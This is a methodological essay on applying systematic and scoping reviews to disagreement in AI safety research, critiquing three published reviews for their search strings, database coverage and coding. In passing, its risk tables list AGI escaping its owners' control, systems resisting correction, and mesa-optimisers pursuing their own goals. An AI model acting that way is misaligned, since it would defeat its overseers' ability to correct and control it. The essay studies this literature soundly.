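# Using systematic reviews to map disagreement in AI safety research

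## Systematic reviews, and where AI safety is debated

A systematic review surveys existing writing on a question, using explicit rules for finding, selecting and analysing documents. Reviewers ideally set these rules before they start, and they publish them so that others can repeat the work. The method developed in medicine, where guideline writers and drug regulators rely on it. Researchers in other fields have since adopted it, and a few have applied it to AI safety, the study of how artificial intelligence systems could fail, escape human control or cause serious harm, and how to prevent this.

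Some people who write about AI safety think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others think the danger is remote or the idea is confused, and some of them argue that it draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Those who take the risk seriously disagree about its size, its timing and the remedies. Anyone who wants to know who holds which view, and why, faces thousands of documents, ranging from philosophy journal articles to forum comments. A systematic review, which follows explicit rules, should give an overview that depends less on which authors the reviewer happens to have read. But medical researchers developed the method to find out how well treatments work, and some parts of it suit the study of a dispute much better than others.

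### The steps of a review

The best-known manual for systematic reviews is the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that has published reviews of health evidence since the 1990s. Cochrane's training slides, *Searching for studies* (2022), divide a review into ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished text. The parts that matter most for what follows are the question, the protocol, the search string, screening, data extraction and synthesis.

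A systematic review needs a question narrow enough to determine which documents to include. Medical reviewers usually specify a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, they might ask whether giving corticosteroids to women at risk of early birth saves more babies than no treatment. The question "What do researchers think about existential risk from AI?" has a population of sorts, but no intervention and no agreed outcome to measure.

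The team next writes a protocol, the plan of the review, and ideally registers it before searching. The reason, according to *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), is that a review involves many judgements, and reviewers who already know the evidence may unintentionally shape the question or the entry criteria around it. *Starting a review* concedes that some prior knowledge is unavoidable, because reviews look back at existing work. The concern about prior knowledge applies with some force to AI safety, where a reviewer may well know which authors are sceptics before writing the criteria that include or exclude them.

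The team then searches one or more databases using a search string, which combines words and operators. A simple string might be "artificial intelligence" AND ("existential risk" OR "loss of control"). Databases commonly match the string against titles, abstracts and keywords, so the search misses a document whose author attacks "AI doom" but uses neither "existential risk" nor "loss of control" in those fields. Reviewers can find some of the missed documents by snowballing, which means following the references and citations of the documents they already have.

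Reviewers screen search results in two stages, first by title and abstract and then by full text. Cochrane wants two people to do this independently, and does not publish reviews by a single person. The randomised trial *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* supports this rule. Its 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from a drug review and a public health review, and the 13% is the average for one person screening alone. A criterion such as "discusses existential risk" leaves more to the reader's judgement than most medical criteria do, so a single screener could easily miss more in a review of AI safety.

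In data extraction, reviewers collect the same items from every document that passed screening. From a clinical trial, they copy the number of patients, the dose and the number of deaths. In a review of a debate, they instead code documents or passages by assigning labels from a codebook, a list of defined categories. The most important label for mapping disagreement is stance, which records whether a text endorses, qualifies, contests or merely describes a claim. Reviewers can copy a death count directly from a trial report, but they often have to interpret a whole argument to determine its stance.

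In synthesis, reviewers put the extracted material together. When studies report comparable numbers, reviewers can use meta-analysis to calculate a combined estimate. Otherwise, they use tables, counts and prose to summarize the material.

### What PRISMA covers

Reviewers often report that they followed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) is the current version. It replaced one from 2009 and contains a 27-item checklist and a flow diagram. Under the checklist, reviewers should give the full search strategy for every database and website, state how many people screened each record, and name studies that nearly qualified and explain why they were excluded. They should also say where readers can find the protocol, or state that there was none.

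The flow diagram counts the documents at each stage of the review. One column starts with records from databases and registers, another with those from websites, organisations and citation searches. The reviewers subtract duplicates, then records they rejected on title and abstract, then full texts they could not obtain or rejected. They give a reason and a number for each group of rejected texts. The included studies appear at the bottom. Page and colleagues distinguish between records, reports and studies. A record is a title or abstract in a database. A report is a document, such as an article or a preprint (a paper posted publicly before peer review). A study is the investigation behind one or more reports.

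All of this concerns reporting. Page and colleagues warn explicitly against using the checklist to judge how well a team conducted its review, and point to other tools for that. A team could search one database with one narrow string, apply a lopsided codebook, describe both faithfully and satisfy every item. Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting the review* that "good reporting cannot improve poor conduct". A PRISMA diagram in a review of AI risk therefore helps readers find the review's weak points, but it does not show that the search was wide or the coding fair.

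Reporting of systematic reviews is often patchy, even in medicine. Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues cite a check of 300 reviews of interventions from November 2020, fewer than half of which gave any information about a protocol or registration.

### Systematic, scoping and narrative reviews

A systematic review in the strict sense answers a specific question by collecting all the evidence that meets fixed criteria. A scoping review aims to establish how much and what kinds of writing exist on a topic, and where the gaps are. Munn, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review or scoping review?*, recommend scoping reviews to researchers who want to clarify concepts or see how others have done research in a field, and note that a scoping review can be a first step towards a systematic one. Both types need a thorough and transparent search. *A scoping review of scoping reviews* (2014)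 adds that scoping suits complex or heterogeneous topics, such as AI safety. Scoping reviews have their own PRISMA extension, PRISMA-ScR, which Page and colleagues advise authors to use alongside the 2020 checklist.

In a narrative review, an author who knows a field selects and discusses the literature without a fixed search procedure. This leaves room for interpretation, and a good narrative review may explain a dispute better than any table of codes. But readers cannot see what the author left out, or why. Lasserson and colleagues name bias as the main problem with such ad hoc searching and selection.

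By these definitions, a map of who argues what about AI risk is closer to a scoping review than to a systematic one, even if it is titled a systematic review. The reason is the kind of evidence that medicine had to summarise. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction*, trace the Cochrane network to the physician Archie Cochrane's complaint in 1979 that his profession had never organised a regularly updated critical summary of all relevant randomised trials. Iain Chalmers and colleagues responded, starting with pregnancy and childbirth. They had many trials, often of the same treatment, with outcomes that anyone could count. Each additional trial of a treatment measures the same quantity again, so pooling the trials makes the estimate more precise, and missing one can distort it.

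Arguments do not add up like this. If ten papers warn that AI could escape human control because their authors all read Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the ten together give a reader no more reason to believe the warning than the first did alone. One paper with a new objection may matter more than all ten. Systematic reviews are also slow compared with AI development. Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues report that a full review often takes more than two years after the protocol appears. Several generations of AI models can come and go in that time.

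### The venues and the indexes

Philosophers and social scientists mostly argue about AI safety in journals. Computer scientists prefer conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where peer-reviewed papers carry the prestige that journal articles have in other fields. Many computer scientists first post their papers on arXiv, an open server for preprints, and some influential papers have appeared only there. For example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems by researchers mainly from Google and OpenAI, is an arXiv preprint.

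Much research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, appears on two connected websites. LessWrong is a community forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, started in 2009. The Alignment Forum is a more technical offshoot that restricts who may post. On both, a serious objection may exist only as a comment on someone else's post. AI companies publish safety reports and research on their own websites. Newspapers carry opinion pieces and interviews, which are the original source for some positions. For example, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained his departure from Google and his fears about AI to *The New York Times* in May 2023.

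Reviewers usually begin with a database of abstracts and citations, either Elsevier's Scopus or Clarivate's Web of Science. According to Elsevier's *Content Coverage Guide*, Scopus held records from 26,591 active peer-reviewed journals in March 2023, along with trade journals, books and 11.7 million conference papers. Its conference coverage is strongest in fields such as computer science, where conference papers make up much of the published research. The guide's list of source types does not include forums, company pages or newspapers. If a journal article cites a forum post, the post may appear in Scopus as a "secondary document", Elsevier's term for an item recorded only from a reference list. These records often have no abstract to search.

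Scopus includes preprints only from 2017 onwards, and only for authors who already have peer-reviewed work in the database, according to Elsevier's *What are preprints?* (2024). This excludes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in 2016, and all preprints by independent researchers who have published only on forums and arXiv. Elsevier's *Overview of Scopus Custom Data* counts more than two million preprints loaded by February 2026. But they appear in a separate tab, according to the help page *How do I work with document search results?* (2025), so a reviewer who exports only the main results misses them. Scopus also records no citations to or from preprints, which matters for bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, authors, citations and the words they use.

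Clarivate separates preprints from its main index more strictly. In 2023 it launched a separate preprint database that includes arXiv, and it stated in *The Preprint Citation Index* that the Web of Science Core Collection contains no preprints. Even a search of "All Databases" omits them unless the user chooses to include them.

| Where people publish | Scopus | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | Yes, if Elsevier's advisory board accepts the title | Yes, for the titles it indexes |
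| Conferences | Full papers, not abstracts alone | Includes proceedings |
| arXiv | Separate tab, 2017 onwards, established authors only | Separate database, off by default |
| Alignment Forum, LessWrong | Not a listed source type | Not among the contents Clarivate lists |
| Company pages | Not a listed source type | Not among the contents Clarivate lists |
| Newspapers | Not a listed source type | Not among the contents Clarivate lists |

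A default search of either index thus returns only the part of the debate that went through journals and conferences. It is hard to predict which side this favours. Many forum writers rate the danger as high, so leaving them out could make the field look less worried than it is. But sceptics also write newspaper columns and newsletters, which the search also misses. Reviewers can add such grey literature (writing published outside journals and academic books) by hand, and guidelines exist for doing so, but they then have to decide which forums and posts to include.

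### Measuring whether coders agree

Once the documents are in, somebody has to label them, and a reader will want to know whether another person would have chosen the same labels. The obvious measure is the percentage of documents on which two coders agree. It flatters the coders whenever one label is rare, and in AI safety papers open dissent from a claim may well be rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

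kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of documents on which the coders would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree on every document and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2025) describes kappa as the proportion of agreement left after removing chance agreement.

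Suppose two coders read the same 100 papers and list the ones that contest the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Each coder lists 5 papers, and 2 papers are on both lists.

| | B: contests | B: does not contest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: contests | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A: does not contest | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two coders give the same label to 94 of the 100 papers (2 "contests" and 92 "does not contest"), so raw agreement is 94%. By chance, both would say "contests" with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and "does not contest" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37. Kappa fits the facts better than raw agreement does, because at least one coder marked eight papers as "contests" but both marked only two of them.

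A coder who marked all 100 papers "does not contest" without reading them would have even higher raw agreement with the other coder, at 95%, but kappa would be 0. If each coder had instead found 50 dissenting papers and they had agreed on 47 of them, raw agreement would again be 94%, but kappa would be 0.88.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement as if coders could have guessed the label of every paper. Real coders do not do this, so kappa understates their agreement when a label is rare. A high kappa also does not prove that the labels are right, because two coders with the same sympathies, or the same misreading of the codebook, can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

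### Four tests of a fair map

A review of a disagreement can go wrong in its search, in what it counts, in its labels, and in what its authors conclude from the totals. This gives four tests, one for each kind of error.

1. It finds the positions. Every serious view in the dispute should have a way into the corpus, the set of documents that the study analyses. A large corpus can fail this test and a small one can pass it. If the best case for a view exists only on a forum or a company page, ten thousand journal articles will not supply it.

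2. It counts a sensible unit. The unit of analysis may be documents, authors, arguments or people, and the choice should fit the question. Medical reviewers learned not to count documents: Li, Higgins and Deeks, in *Collecting data*, make the study the unit and tell reviewers to link its several reports. An argument about AI that its author publishes as a forum post, a preprint and a conference paper is still one argument, and one person's.

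3. It codes stance accurately. A paper that summarises the case for extinction risk in order to reject it mentions all the same words as a paper that endorses it. The coders need definitions that separate the two, a second reader, an agreement figure for the rare labels as well as the common ones, and preferably some check against what the authors say they meant.

4. It does not treat counts of papers as degrees of support. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, discuss the medical version of this mistake, vote counting, in which reviewers tally the studies for and against. They reject it outright when the tally depends on statistical significance. Even in its acceptable form it gives no information about the size of an effect and ignores the size of the studies, and they note that reviewers often do it unawares, with phrases like "most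 studies found". Counting papers about AI risk has a further defect. People who consider a danger imaginary seldom write papers about it, so 40 papers that endorse a claim and 4 that contest it may say more about who chose to write than about what researchers believe.

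## A PRISMA review of AGI risk that kept sixteen articles

In August 2020, McLean, Read and colleagues, a team from Australia and Britain, searched three databases for journal articles on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their review, *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), uses "AGI" for any non-human agent with human-level intelligence or above, including superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people). Several of them study human factors, or how people and technical systems fail together, and they treated AGI as a hazard to catalogue.

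The review's examples of current AI are Siri, Alexa and Tesla's cars, and ChatGPT was still two years away, so it is now a historical document. But it is short and includes its rules, so a reader can trace how most of them affected the result.

### From 136 records to 16 articles

McLean and colleagues followed the 2009 version of PRISMA. On 26 August 2020 they found 61 records in Scopus, 58 in Web of Science and 17 in the database of the Association for Computing Machinery.

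| Step | Change | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Records from three databases | | 136 |
| Removing duplicates | −39 | 97 |
| Screening titles and abstracts | −80 | 17 |
| Reading full texts | −6 | 11 |
| Adding articles from bibliographies | +5 | 16 |

The reviewers do not state how many people screened the records, although screening eliminated most of them. In the last step, they picked 18 promising titles from the bibliographies of accepted articles and included five. Nearly a third of the final set came from outside the database search, which suggests that the search missed a good deal of relevant work.

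Following bibliographies also tends to keep a reviewer within one circle of authors. Several of the sixteen articles share authors or journals, so they are not sixteen independent opinions. Two come from a single issue of the journal *Informatica*, two from a single issue of *AI & Society*, and two from the journal that later published the review. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum wrote one article together and a second with Roman Yampolskiy, which applies a model from the first. Yampolskiy is also the sole author of a third.

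The team extracted six items from each article: author and year, domain, type of AGI, method of analysis, risks, and proposed controls. Eight of the sixteen articles are philosophical discussions, which argue from existing theories and concepts. Five use models, two assess existing risk standards or United Nations law, and one is a survey of university students in Taiwan. Thirteen of the articles do not specify what the AGI would do.

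McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories:

- AGI removing itself from the control of its owners or managers
- AGI with unsafe goals, whether people supplied them or the system developed them
- the development of unsafe AGI, for example in a race to be first
- AGI with poor ethics, morals and values
- inadequate management of AGI
- existential risks

The last is a possible consequence of the other five, so the categories overlap, and an article could fall under several.

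### What the exclusions removed

The team excluded seven kinds of writing. Most of these exclusions are common in systematic reviews, but together they are poorly suited to a field where people argue mostly outside journals.

The rule against conference papers is hard to defend because McLean and colleagues wanted the peer-reviewed literature, which in computer science includes conference papers. They acknowledge among their limitations that publishing new research at conferences is standard practice in the discipline.

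The rule against grey literature excluded a 2017 working paper in which Baum surveyed 45 AGI projects, even though McLean and colleagues rely on it throughout their discussion. The rule also excluded newspapers and blogs, where sceptics often make their case, as the bibliography of *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) shows.

Medical reviewers have good reason to exclude earlier reviews, to avoid counting the same trials twice. McLean and colleagues followed the same rule, which excluded a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic AGI risk, with 314 references. They still used the survey's division of risk controls into three groups.

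*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a direct reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is one of the arXiv papers that the review could not include. It examines a few tasks essential to the kind of reasoning Bostrom worries about, and concludes that the concern is misplaced and that policy on data access and storage deserves the attention instead. Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) is also on arXiv, but it is one of the sixteen because a journal published it too.

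The review probably lost little by excluding editorials, but it lost a lot by excluding books, starting with *Superintelligence*. In their introduction, McLean and colleagues cite two extreme responses to the AGI debate: doing nothing, because AGI may never arrive, and letting AGI destroy humanity and take its place. They cite a chapter in an edited book for the first and a book for the second, so neither source could enter the review. However, they applied the rule unevenly, since their bibliography lists one of the sixteen articles, by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, as a chapter in an edited book.

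The seventh rule excluded "commentaries on the different viewpoints" about AI at or above human level. This is the most damaging of the seven rules for mapping disagreement, because such a map needs articles that compare and weigh two positions.

*Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, by the philosopher and lawyer John Danaher, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines* in 2015 but is not among the sixteen articles. Danaher compares Bostrom's defence of AI risk with an argument that some believers make about God, and suggests that the comparison either discredits the worry about AI or gives a further reason to share it. The preprint's keywords include "Artificial General Intelligence" and "AI risk", both of which fit the team's search terms. McLean and colleagues do not name the article, so readers cannot tell whether the search missed it or a screener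 rejected it as commentary.

### Assuming that AGI will be created

McLean and colleagues write in their "Protocol" paragraph that they "have assumed that AGI will be created". In their introduction, they acknowledge "much scepticism among experts" about this.

The assumption is legitimate for some purposes. An engineer can list the ways a reactor might fail before anyone has decided to build it, and the list is useful even to people who think the reactor will never be built. The findings are conditional on the reactor being built, and they remain sound as long as they are presented that way.

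In a review, though, the assumption also affects which documents are included. The eligibility rules required an article to focus on the risks of AGI. An article arguing that AGI is impossible, or too remote to plan for, has no AGI risks to list, so it counts as off topic, and the final table gives no sign that such views exist. The sixteen articles are therefore not evidence that researchers expect AGI, because the team started from that assumption when selecting them.

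In a 2024 summary of the review, the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published lists of AI risks, gives the six categories and the number of articles but leaves out the "if". McLean and colleagues are not consistent about that assumption either, and write in their abstract, without qualification, that AGI "poses great risk".

Even so, one of the sixteen articles, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017), examines a dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. They differ on whether people could contain a superintelligent AI, whether people could give it safe goals, and whether it would develop safe goals by itself. Baum and colleagues found that such differences in judgement can greatly affect the estimated risk of catastrophe. The review's table lists the article as a source for two risks, failed containment and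 unsafe goals. The data sheet had no column for stance, so the reviewers had nowhere to record that the two experts disagreed about these risks.

Other conflicts disappeared in the same way. Goertzel and Pitt recommend developing advanced AGI sooner rather than later. Reinmar Nindler, who wrote another of the sixteen articles, recommends an international treaty to regulate AI research, with an enforcement agency and force as a last resort. The table lists both under risk controls without noting the conflict. It mentions sceptics only once, in the "dangers of AI denialism", which the team listed among the risks it extracted from a 2019 article by the philosopher Torres.

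### The search string

The team's search string combines five names for the technology with nine words related to danger or harm. The names are artificial general intelligence, artificial superintelligence, strong AI, technological singularity and technological explosion. The nine words include safety, risk, threat, security and value.

Neither list includes "alignment". Adding it to the danger words would have changed little, because a paper would still have needed one of the five names. To find alignment papers that used none of those names, the team would have had to search for alignment research as a separate topic.

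The search string also includes few names for the technology. McLean and colleagues rightly complain that the field has no settled vocabulary, and they list seven terms that the sixteen articles use for machine intelligence at human level and above. The string omits four of these terms, including "superintelligent AI".

They also printed the search string without brackets. Brackets matter because a database applies AND and OR in a fixed order rather than from left to right, much as arithmetic puts multiplication before addition. Web of Science applies AND first. Clarivate's *Search Operators* gives the example *copper OR lead AND algae*, which finds every record that mentions copper, plus those that mention both lead and algae. A search for algae together with either metal has to be written *(copper OR lead) AND algae*.

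A shortened version of the team's string shows the difference:

- As printed: "strong AI" OR "technological singularity" AND safety OR risk
- As Web of Science reads it: "strong AI" OR ("technological singularity" AND safety) OR risk
- As the team must have meant it: ("strong AI" OR "technological singularity") AND (safety OR risk)

On the second reading, the word "risk" alone is enough for a match, so the search returns articles on heart disease and bank loans. Scopus used the opposite order, with OR first, according to Elsevier's help page *How can I best use the Advanced search?* (2024), so the printed string would have had the intended meaning there.

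The team got 58 records from Web of Science rather than millions, so they must have grouped the terms in some way when they ran the search. The missing brackets probably did not change which articles they found. But nobody can repeat the search exactly from the printed version, which also does not specify whether the words had to appear in the title, the abstract or anywhere in the record. Feldner (2025), in *Boolean searches in Scopus*, announced that Scopus would switch to processing AND before OR by early 2026, so the printed string should now return the wrong records there too.

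### Which question the review answers

McLean and colleagues wrote that books, white papers, blogs and conference papers on AGI risk had multiplied, but that nobody knew how much of this had led to formal scientific study. They kept their review narrow because measuring that requires separating journal articles from the rest. They also worried that policymakers might underrate a danger discussed mainly outside peer-reviewed work, since bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed work. They stated that the debate among experts was "not in the scope of this review".

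They reported a "dearth of peer reviewed literature", which is believable for August 2020. Sotala and Yampolskiy's bibliography supports this, since fewer than a third of its 314 sources were peer-reviewed journal articles. But sixteen is still too low a count of peer-reviewed work on AGI risk, because the review left out conference papers and searched with a narrow vocabulary.

The review by McLean and colleagues cannot show what experts think about AGI risk. It covered journal articles by people who had chosen to write about the risks on the premise that AGI was coming. The only survey among the sixteen articles was of students. The review lists the dangers those articles named, although its research question, "What are the risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence?", makes it sound like a list of real dangers.

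### Later reviews

The team does not seem to have updated the review. Team members later analysed imagined AGI systems in detail, which fits their complaint that most authors never specify what the AGI would do. In *Forecasting Emergent Risks in Advanced AI systems*, McLean, King and colleagues (2022) studied an AGI that manages road transport. In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, Baber and colleagues studied one that runs an uncrewed combat aircraft, a military use that the review had found no articles about.

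A later review, *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), searched more widely. The reviewers started from 1,781 documents, kept 86, and derived 13 categories of large-scale risk from them, including loss of control. They accepted conference papers, reports, books and working papers, and they printed their search strings with brackets. However, AGI is only one of their three names for the technology, and they also left out non-academic sources because they wanted to know how academics discuss the subject. Reviews of AI risk in general may contain little about AGI. Only 4 of the 74 documents in *The AI risk repository* (2024) focus on it.

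In the closest successor, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review what authors assume when they write about existential risk from AI. They searched Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 for combinations of AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and did not require the word AGI. They found 233 records and kept 81 papers. At least two of the reviewers read each of the 81.

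Bareis and colleagues include critical journal articles from before August 2020 that are not among McLean's sixteen. In one, from 2017, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio accuse futurist writers of presenting misleading and sometimes contradictory scenarios. Even so, Bareis and colleagues found few critics, and remark that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere". They count this as a limitation of their study, since they had chosen the two databases as a mark of academic quality.

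Bareis and colleagues are critics of the idea of existential risk from AI. They want attention to move to how companies and states use AI now, whereas McLean and colleagues call for much more research on AGI risk. Both teams read the 2019 article by Torres. McLean's team took from it the race to build AGI, the problem of controlling AGI and the danger of denial, while Bareis's team used it as an example of speculation about a sudden loss of control.

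## A review of 383 papers and the scope of AI safety

McLean's and Bareis's teams both searched for writing about one kind of danger. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed AI safety as a whole in *AI Safety for Everyone* and asked how well the research fits the field's association with existential risk. Balint Gyevnar is a computer scientist, then at the University of Edinburgh, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University. Their review appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and a preprint describes the method.

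"AI Safety for Everyone" objects to equating AI safety with preventing existential catastrophe. It argues that doing so may drive away researchers who work on safe systems for other reasons, give the public a false idea of the field, and turn people who doubt the catastrophe against safety measures in general. The paper therefore reviews which risks safety papers address, from the design of an AI system to its decommissioning, and what remedies researchers propose.

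### Three layers of search terms

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and author keywords in Scopus and Web of Science, and closed the search on 1 November 2023. A paper had to contain at least one term from each of three layers.

| Layer | Terms |
|---|---|
| AI | "AI", "AGI", "frontier AI", "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "reinforcement learning" and similar |
| Safety | safe*, robust*, align* |
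| Life cycle | Words for design, deployment, operation and removal, such as model*, system, data*, train*, online, delet* |

The asterisk stands for any ending, so safe* matches "safer" and "safety".

The life-cycle layer can hardly exclude anything, because a paper needs to match only one of its terms and nearly all machine-learning abstracts contain "model", "data", "system" or "training". In practice, the query matches any machine-learning paper that contains some form of "safe", "robust" or "align". Researchers often call their new methods "robust", so there should be far more matches than the 2,666 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh report after removing duplicates. They probably applied a further limit not mentioned in the preprint, in which case nobody can repeat the search from the printed query.

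They also snowballed from 11 seed papers that they considered highly influential, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some of the others, such as Yampolskiy's timeline of AI failures, are by people known for worrying about advanced AI. Others are ordinary engineering, such as a survey of machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. Snowballing added 117 papers, for a total of 2,783. They screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383, about one in seven.

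Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh excluded papers on three grounds:

- The paper does not focus mainly on AI.
- Its stated motivation does not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms.
- It concerns one narrow application and offers no wider lessons for AI safety.

The review followed guidelines from software engineering rather than PRISMA. The preprint does not give the number of papers rejected at each stage or on each ground, or the number of people who screened them, all of which PRISMA requires. The authors have since made their data set public, so readers can at least check which papers they kept.

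### Four clusters and eight risks

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh first mapped the topics of the 383 papers using VOSviewer, a program that shows which terms occur together in titles and abstracts. The map has four clusters. The largest contains words about people, health and society, along with trust and accountability. The second covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and particularly how to keep the system within set limits while it learns. The third covers supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and centres on accuracy when the data are noisy. The fourth covers adversarial attacks, which alter an input to fool a model, and defences against them.

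They then read the papers in full, added keywords to each, and sorted them into eight types of risk, building on an earlier scheme from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The table lists the types from most to least frequent.

| Type of risk | Typical problems |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Wrong labels, extreme values, corrupted inputs |
| Lack of monitoring | Models whose workings nobody can inspect, privacy violations |
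| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices |
| Lack of control enforcement | Goals that do not match human preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break constraints while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Manipulated inputs, poisoned training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Systems that modify themselves or resist correction, malevolent or superintelligent AI |

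Papers that discuss existential risk directly belong to the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite three examples, all written by Yampolskiy alone. But the size of this group does not measure how much research concerns existential risk, because other groups cover related problems. For example, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh discuss mesa-optimisation under control enforcement. In mesa-optimisation, training produces a system that is itself an optimiser and may pursue a goal of its own. Many people who fear losing control of AI consider this problem central.

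The preprint does not report how many of the 383 papers are about existential risk. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article for policy readers, Kasirzadeh (2025) writes that only "a very small fraction" dealt explicitly with extinction, a narrower category than existential risk. She adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test concrete remedies.

The preprint contains no kappa or other measure of agreement between coders. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that choosing keywords introduces some bias but believe its effect is minimal because they annotated so many papers. This is a mistake because a large sample evens out only random errors. If the coders lean the same way on every paper, the bias is as large with 383 papers as with 20.

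### Does public debate equate safety with existential risk?

The argument that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh build on these results has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Public debate ties AI safety to existential risk.
2. Peer-reviewed research on AI safety mostly deals with concrete problems.
3. Therefore AI safety is broader than public debate suggests.

They support the first premise with references rather than measuring it. These include the Wikipedia article on AI safety and a 2023 statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They also cite *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), in which Lazar and Nelson object that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from current systems.

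Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, provide better evidence because they collect definitions. The Alignment Forum's founders say they created the site mainly because misaligned AI "may pose the greatest risk to our civilization". In a 2021 research agenda, which is also one of the 11 seed papers, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define their field with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) describes an exclusive focus on existential risk as a popular position in the AI safety community, held because the stakes there are considered highest. These examples support the premise, but they also show that the narrow definition comes partly from safety researchers themselves and is not simply a public misunderstanding.

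Official documents often use "safety" more broadly. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the term appears to cover everything from civil rights and labour disruption to biosecurity in the American Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that influential international reports often present safety as managing the full range of risks from advanced AI. The first premise therefore holds for some of the public debate, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not show how much.

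### What "robust" brings in

The second premise depends on which papers count as AI safety research, and the search string largely determined that. Statisticians call a method robust if it still gives good results when some of the data are wrong or extreme. They used the word this way long before anyone wrote about AI safety, and machine-learning researchers adopted it from them.

Two papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite under noise and outliers use "robust" in the statistical sense. In *A robust approach to model-based classification based on trimming and constraints*, Cappozzo, Greselin and Murphy (2019) developed a way to sort items into groups when some training examples are mislabeled. It sets aside the least plausible observations while estimating what each group looks like. They tried it on samples of Irish honey, some of them adulterated. The title alone matches all three layers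 of the query, because it contains "robust" and "model", and its subtitle contains "semi-supervised learning".

In *Distantly-Supervised Named Entity Recognition with Noise-Robust Learning*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a program to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They labelled the training text automatically by matching words against a knowledge base, which leaves some names unlabelled and others mislabelled. They reduced the effect of these errors with a training method that is less sensitive to them and discards doubtful labels.

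Neither paper mentions safety in its abstract or introduction, so it is hard to see how either passed the second exclusion rule, which required papers to state a need for safe AI algorithms.

"Safe" also has a technical meaning. In safe semi-supervised learning, an algorithm counts as safe if adding unlabelled data does not make it less accurate. At least three papers in the review's bibliography have this phrase in their titles.

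Searching for "robust*" still made sense. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* covers systems that meet conditions unlike those in training, and robustness is one of the three main headings in DeepMind's scheme. People could be injured if a hospital or carmaker relies on a classifier that fails on bad data. A search without the word would have missed much research that nearly everyone accepts as AI safety. But the word also brings in ordinary statistics, which the screeners had to filter out, and judging by the two papers, they seem not to have done so strictly. The largest category was also the one where the statistical meaning is most common.

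Suppose, for illustration, that 19 of the 383 papers, or 5%, were about existential risk. If Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had removed a quarter of the 383 as ordinary statistics, the share would still be below 7%. The loose meaning of "robust" inflates the amount of concrete safety research, but removing such papers would probably not overturn the second premise. Missing documents could have a much larger effect. Adding 345 documents about existential risk to the original 383 would raise the share to half, and the forums that the review left out hold thousands of posts.

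### What the venues and the query leave out

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of this. In their limitations section, they call LessWrong and the Alignment Forum central platforms for some communities and say that a comprehensive analysis would include them. They also note that safety researchers often publish first on arXiv, that snowballing only partly compensates for this, and that a single search captures the field at one moment. They ask readers to interpret the findings with caution.

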